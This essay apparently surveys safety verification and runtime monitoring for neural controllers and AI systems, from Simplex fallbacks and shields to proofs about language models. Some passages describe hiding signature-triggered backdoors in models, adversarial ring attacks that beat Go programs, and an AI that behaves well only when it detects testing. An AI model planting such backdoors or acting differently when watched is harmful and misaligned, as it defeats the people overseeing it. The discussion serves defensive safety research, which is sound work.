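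Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, search backwards for an action that is early enough. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. The repair works as follows:

1. A verifier computes the reachable set step by step until it includes an unsafe state.
2. The search tries other actions one step earlier. If none leads to safety, it goes back another step and looks for a longer safe continuation.
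3. A solver chooses one action per cell that meets all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original controller.
4. The verifier resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the procedure finds a repair, the new controller is provably safe for the chosen number of steps, or for all time if the reachable set stops growing. The procedure can also end without an answer.

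In a simulated cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues repaired all five controllers they had trained and proved that none would ever hit a car ahead travelling at constant speed. The mean reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. In another task, a simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 random runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe until 39 cells were changed. The original car may have had a rare fault, or the sets the verifier computed may have been too large to prove it safe.

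Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables, and the search becomes expensive when the decisive action lies many steps back.

### A fallback and a switch

The Simplex architecture leaves the learned controller unchanged and limits its authority. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a fallback controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

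The switch to the fallback has to happen while recovery is still possible. In the example, the fallback is the rule that pushes x towards 0, which can keep |x| at or below 5 from any state in that range. The decision module computes the next state for each action the network proposes and switches if that state is outside the range. At x = 4, it accepts any u up to 0.2. A module that checked only the current state would have to allow for the worst action, u = 1, and switch once x passed 3.33.

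As long as the equation is right, no network can cause a crash in this system, however badly it has learned.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback does not have to perform the network's task. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that keeps military jets from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up but cannot complete a mission.

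In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever after a switch, so one bad output ends the network's use. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control to the network and retrained it during operation to make such outputs rarer. They applied the design to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation. With these checks, neural networks in a case study steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands. The method makes more fallbacks usable, but the checks must finish in time and still rely on a model of the aircraft.

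### Shields computed from a specification

A shield blocks individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, such as "never hit a wall".

For a specification of this kind, the calculation works backwards from the states that violate it. It marks those states, then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. Every unmarked state then has at least one action that cannot lead to a marked state, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks the actions that could.

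Suppose a robot in a corridor moves as many cells as its current speed, which it can raise or lower by 1 before each move. It has speed 2 and four free cells ahead. Speeding up to 3 would leave one free cell after the move. The next move would cover at least two cells, so the robot would hit the wall. The shield therefore blocks speeding up, even though the crash would come one move later. It allows the robot to keep its speed or brake.

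Shields need not make an agent worse at its task. In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar benefit in a grid world with a pursuer. The shield there was designed for the worst possible pursuer, so the agent could learn its task without also having to learn to escape by trial and error.

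A program generated the model for that shield directly from the grid world's code. No such code exists for a real robot, and Alshiekh and colleagues say their method's main drawback is that it needs a model of unsafe actions.

### The smallest correction that keeps a barrier condition

For continuous actions, a filter can adjust the network's output just enough to keep a barrier function h from falling too fast. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. At every moment, the filter solves

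minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over the permitted u,
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here u_net is the network's output, and the left side of the condition is the rate at which h changes. The condition is linear in u and the quantity to minimise is quadratic, so a computer can solve the problem quickly.

The earlier example with gusts of up to 0.5 had the barrier function h(x) = 2.5 − |x|, which must keep at least 80% of its value at each step. At x = 2, h is 0.5, so the next x may be at most 2.1. The worst gust would make the next x equal to 1.2 × 2 + u + 0.5 = 2.9 + u, so u must be −0.8 or lower. The filter therefore leaves a network output of −0.9 unchanged but replaces −0.3 with −0.8.

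How often a filter acts depends mostly on how bad the controller is. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) studies an automatic assistant that shares control with a pilot. In four fault scenarios, the filter was active 67 to 100% of the time. Without the filter, the faults made tracking errors 8 to 77% larger than those of the pilot alone. The filter kept the errors within 14% of the pilot's, and in the worst scenario they were 13% smaller.

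The correction can also upset the controller's behaviour in ways that h does not measure. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) starts from a flight controller that stays stable even if the aircraft responds about 2.5 times as strongly as expected. A standard filter kept the pitch rate within its limits, but the loop no longer had that tolerance in general while the filter was active.

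### A filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot, who tried to break the limits on purpose. Because the aircraft has too many state variables for the usual calculation, the filter blends two commands instead of solving an optimisation problem:

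u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. Simulating that turn from the current state gives h, the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the turn. λ rises from almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies freely, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. The constant β determines how early the filter starts to intervene.

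The filter completed all 14 test points in five flights, keeping the aircraft out of forbidden airspace and within its altitude limits. In the altitude test, the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into forbidden airspace, λ stayed close to 1.

The protection had drawbacks. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth, and the filter began to act quite far from the floor. The g-force also exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real actuators were more complicated than the modeled ones. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter did not control airspeed, and the model left out changes in airspeed.

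These flights are good evidence that such a filter can run on a full-size aircraft with an uncooperative pilot. A network might fail differently from a person, but the theory requires few assumptions about who issues the commands.

### Does containment avoid verifying the network?

In the Simplex example, the proof holds for any network, so it remains valid after retraining, which would invalidate a proof about the network itself. This is a big practical advantage, especially for networks too large to verify.

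But the proof now depends on the model, the sensors and the fallback. If x actually grows by 30% a step, the fallback can recover only from the smaller range calculated earlier, |x| ≤ 3.33, but the decision module still lets the network take x to 4.5. By the time the module switches, the fallback cannot stop x from growing. A sensor that reads 4.9 when x is 5.1 causes the same kind of failure. A safety margin can cover errors of known size, but it makes the module switch to the fallback earlier.

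Networks that process sensor data may also need verification. If the decision module on a taxiing aircraft gets its position from the same camera network as the controller, one misread image can give both the wrong position. The designers then have to bound the camera network's errors or add an independent sensor.

The safe set can also change during operation. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) studies barrier certificates that become invalid when a new obstacle appears. In one benchmark, repairing the certificate for one obstacle took 68 seconds, compared with about 25 minutes to compute a new one. For another obstacle, repair took 13.5 seconds, while computing a new certificate did not succeed within two hours. Local repair is a clear improvement, but it is still too slow for an obstacle that a vehicle will reach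 in five seconds.

The hardest requirement to meet may be a safe fallback. An aircraft with free airspace around it can fall back on a level turn. For a car in dense, fast traffic, braking hard could cause a collision from behind, and continuing could cause one in front. The decision module has no fallback to switch to if no known action is safe.

### Why a Go program has no such monitor

Go avoids the problems with sensors and models because the program knows the position and the rules exactly. In principle, a shield could work backwards from finished games, mark every position in which the opponent can force a win, and block any move into one. Chess players have tables computed this way for positions with up to seven pieces, but the calculation for Go would have to cover around 10^170 positions.

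A monitor that recognised every losing move without such a table would have to be as good as a perfect player. From any winning position, a program could pick randomly among the moves the monitor allowed. Each move would preserve the win, and the superko rule prevents endless repetition, so the program would eventually win without needing KataGo's network.

Go also has no safe fallback like a pilot's option to abandon a mission and fly home, because the specification is to win and even a cautious move gives the opponent a turn. A fallback would have to win from every position that the network had not yet lost. Neither another strong program nor a deeper search could guarantee that, since ring attacks have beaten both.

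Partial monitors are possible. The hand-written rule against early passes was one, though it left KataGo open to a new attack. A similar routine could detect rings and count their liberties exactly. But it would not find the move that saves the ring, and it would have missed the gift attack, which used no rings.

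## Can worst-case guarantees extend to large, general systems?

Go has exact rules, and a lost game is a clear failure. But a chatbot or general-purpose agent acts among people, and nobody has a complete model of its surroundings or a full list of outcomes to avoid. Some researchers still want such systems to come with proofs of safety. Critics doubt that proofs can cover the harms that matter most. So far, verifiers can handle only narrow properties of small language models.

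### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme with three parts. A world model predicts what an AI system's output would do to the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. No output takes effect until it passes the verifier. The AI system can therefore be large and opaque, as with the Simplex architecture.

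One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxins, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The system has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from black-box simulators trained on data to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 1, improvised tests, to level 10, proofs short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where testers know how much their tests leave uncovered.

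A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a policy is provably safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 10,000 steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that is about 90%. For people, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict anyone's choices, but if the set includes every way a driver might swerve, the verifier may be unable to approve any action.

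### Why supporters think it could work

An AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof covering all inputs would rule this out. Testing also misses ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but structural engineers rely on estimates and safety margins rather than proofs that a bridge will stand.

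Proofs may also become easier to produce. An untrusted AI system could search for them, since a checker of a few hundred lines of code would reject a wrong one. To train such a system, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having one model translate published mathematics into formal statements and another try to prove them. If a proof succeeds and the statement is as useful for proving other results as the original was, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data. But a formal statement can be true and useful and still differ from what the human author meant, which could matter a lot for a safety specification.

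Another argument is that a world model can be much simpler than a policy. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than any policy that plays chess well. Go also has simple rules, but knowing them exactly has not made it feasible to prove that a Go program plays well.

### What critics doubt

The DNA example shows why critics are sceptical. Whether a new virus is dangerous depends on how it affects a human body over months or years, and nobody can simulate that. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. According to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, about 40% of human RNA is still unexplained.

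A simulation also needs data to start from. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

Misinformation is hard to define and to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a specification that banned only false content would allow it. The damage also depends on who sees a chatbot's answer and where they repost it.

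Critics also stress that a proof about a model does not guarantee what will happen in the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered the design's logic for all legal inputs, but not the descent itself or a defective transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Even a valid proof about a chatbot would be of limited use to someone using it over the internet, because they cannot tell whether the network answering them is the one that was verified.

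Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point against those who rely on testing, but it does not make an accurate model easier to build. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every possible plan. KataGo's adversaries, for example, found winning traps even though a novice could beat them at ordinary Go.

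A more convincing reply is that engineers can choose what to build. No algorithm can verify every control loop, but engineers can use only loops that are easy to verify. They can also choose specifications that do not mention harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that only people with the right credentials can log into, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser could compare each order with a list of known sequences without simulating a body. But it might accept a new pathogen that was not on the list.

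### What the programme has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a version of this programme since 2024. ARIA's version originally aimed to show that advanced AI can work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a planned award of £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work.

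ARIA cancelled that award. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. His successor, Nora Ammann, moves the money to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

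The first target is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, is a good precedent. Its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

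As of October 2026, ARIA was still recruiting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The current round closes on 31 October, and a separate team will attack each verified system, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann's plan, which runs to the end of 2027, describes demonstrations ARIA hopes for, not completed ones.

Verifying software is a much narrower goal than proving that a general AI system will not hurt people. ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress and the political outlook, not to the critics' objections. But in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann accepts part of their case, writing that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and getting these right for a real system remains hard. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software but argues that it cannot replace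 work on AI safety. A verified firewall could keep a hostile AI system out of a power station, but the proof would not cover the AI system.

### How much can verifiers prove about language models?

A proof about a language model must cover the huge number of ways to word a sentence. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five versions, there are 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, sentences to check. Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They enclose all versions of a word in one continuous set, which also contains many points that match no word. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes as these sets.

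Size is a serious obstacle. The small vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could only partly verify had at most 76,000 parameters, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates that this GPT-2's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same for every change to the embeddings up to a given size. Of the 50 texts tested, 40% received a certificate for changes of up to 0.002, which are probably far too small to turn one word into another.

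These certificates should not count as proofs yet. The method multiplies its error bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the texts, but some certificates were apparently false. A factor of 2 removed all the known errors on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but raising the factor until the known errors disappear does not rule out others. The checks covered 150 different texts, so by the 3/n rule the error rate on similar texts could still be as high as 2%.

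*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies a property that matters to researchers who try to interpret a model's internal values. Because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated topics, researchers train a simpler stand-in for part of the model, with units called features that each tend to match one topic. Sparse autoencoders are stand-ins that reproduce the values at a layer, while transcoders reproduce the output of the multi-layer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

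Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in R faithful to the original computation M on a set H if

‖M(x) − R(x)‖∞ ≤ δ for every x in H,

where δ is small and the left side is the largest difference in any single value. For an autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, they proved a typical δ below 1. That is not especially small, since changes of wording alter the layer's own values by similar amounts. The gap grew in later layers. Loose bounds do not fully explain this, because attacks found larger differences there too. When they included the verifier's bounds in the autoencoder's training, the proven gap at layer 6 shrank by about 90%.

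Each of these proofs starts in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff recorded the values that sample sentences produced at a layer and built a set containing them, because verifiers cannot yet propagate a useful set through the whole model. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every output of one block falls inside the set they verified for the next. At layer 6, the verified set is about five times too small for that.

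None of these results proves a limit on what a model can write over a whole conversation. A proof that a model never gives useful instructions for building a weapon would also need a formal definition of "useful instructions".

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A proof can be shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers that output the largest number in a list. They proved lower bounds on accuracy, the share of lists that a network gets right.

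Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million, establishes its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. If an engineer finds that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a shorter proof could use this. For each of the 2,016 pairs of a largest number and a smaller one, it would bound how much the smaller one can disturb the answer, then assume that all the smaller numbers in a list disturb it as much as the worst one does. Some lists that the network gets right would fail this check, so the proven accuracy would be below the true one. Using one worst-case bound for all pairs would make the proof even shorter and the result even looser.

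*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. A wrong explanation produces a poor bound but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still checks every step against the actual weights. The bound therefore also measures how good the explanation is.

The main obstacle is that trained weights differ from any simple algorithm by many small errors with no pattern. One hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that uses only their size has to allow for a total of 1, and the gap between the bound and the actual error compounds from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues studied only single-layer networks without multi-layer perceptrons, and they did not manage to shorten every part of the proof.

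Another option is to replace the network with code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Once the code replaces the network, stray errors in the weights no longer matter. But this works only for skills that someone can express as a program simple enough to verify, and no such program is known for playing Go as well as KataGo.

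### Estimating the chance of a very unlikely output

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Such methods could estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in any practical number of tests.

For example, suppose a model produces a forbidden output whenever an internal margin drops below 0. In 10,000 sample runs, the margin averages 6, with a standard deviation of 1, and seems to follow a bell curve. Extending the curve below 0 puts the probability of a forbidden output at about 10⁻⁹, although no run came close to failing. But if one input in a million triggers a separate mechanism that also produces the forbidden output, the true probability is about a thousand times higher than this estimate. The 10,000 runs would very probably have missed that mechanism.

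Knowing the model's internal structure would make such estimates more reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two independent safeguards that each fail at most once in 1,000 cases, so both fail together at most once in a million. The two would not be independent if one strange input could defeat both, so researchers need to know whether the safeguards share any weaknesses.

Even an accurate estimate covers only ordinary use, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

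### Faults that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that someone who trains a network for others can hide a fault in it. One method in the paper uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The faulty network behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the fault, which cryptographers assume no efficient method can do.

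This version of the attack works on any model, but only against testers who cannot inspect the model's internals. For certain training methods that use random features, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a fault from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker can follow the prescribed training method, use the prescribed data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

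Under these assumptions, neither practical testing nor estimates of rare outputs can rule out a planted fault. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training creates faults this well hidden. An automatic search found KataGo's weakness with rings, which nobody had planted.

A sound verifier would never certify the faulty network, because the fault is a counterexample. If an efficient sound verifier could also reliably certify honest networks of the same kind, it could be used to distinguish them from faulty ones. The theorem rules this out where the fault is hidden even from someone with the weights, so in those cases an efficient sound verifier must usually fail to certify the honest networks as well.

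Developers can still train a different kind of network that is easy to certify, and buyers can refuse any network without a certificate. A complete verifier may finish on small networks even though its worst-case running time is exponential. A runtime check on each output works even if the network has hidden behavior, provided someone can specify which outputs are safe.

### Do larger models resist attack better?

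Ladner and Althoff provide some evidence on model size. They tested how rewording a sentence affects the features that stand-ins report for five language models. One attack replaced a single word with a synonym, and another rephrased the whole sentence. They listed the 20 most active features before and after each attack, then calculated a score by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. A score of 1 means that the two lists contain the same features. The table gives averages over layers.

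| Model | Parameters | Autoencoder: synonym | Autoencoder: rephrased | Transcoder: synonym | Transcoder: rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

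GPT-2, the smallest model, has the lowest scores with autoencoders and the highest with transcoders, so size has no consistent benefit. The differences may be due more to the autoencoders and transcoders than to the models. These scores are only indirect evidence about robustness because they concern features rather than answers, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards. However, the synonym attack changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so the model itself is fragile too.

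More computation per answer may help general models less than it helped KataGo. When a Go search looks far enough ahead to reach a capture, applying the rules exposes the network's misjudgement. A language model that reviews its own reasoning uses the same network that made the mistake, so it may repeat the mistake. Extra computation should be more useful when the model can run code or call a proof checker, because their results do not depend on the model's judgement.

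The Go results show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee robustness. They also give some reason for pessimism about general systems, because the defences failed even in Go, where conditions favoured the defenders. An AI assistant accepts a far wider range of inputs than a Go program, and its developers often cannot define a failure precisely.

The Go attacks were tested on a single game, against programs with similar designs. Those programs were probably vulnerable largely because rings of stones were rare in their training games, and nobody knows whether language models have gaps that are as easy to exploit. A Go program has to answer every move, and one mistake can lose the game, whereas an assistant can decline a request or hand it to a person, and its operator can block someone who keeps probing for weaknesses. The Go attackers trained against frozen programs they could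 query without limit, so their success is weak evidence about systems with these protections.
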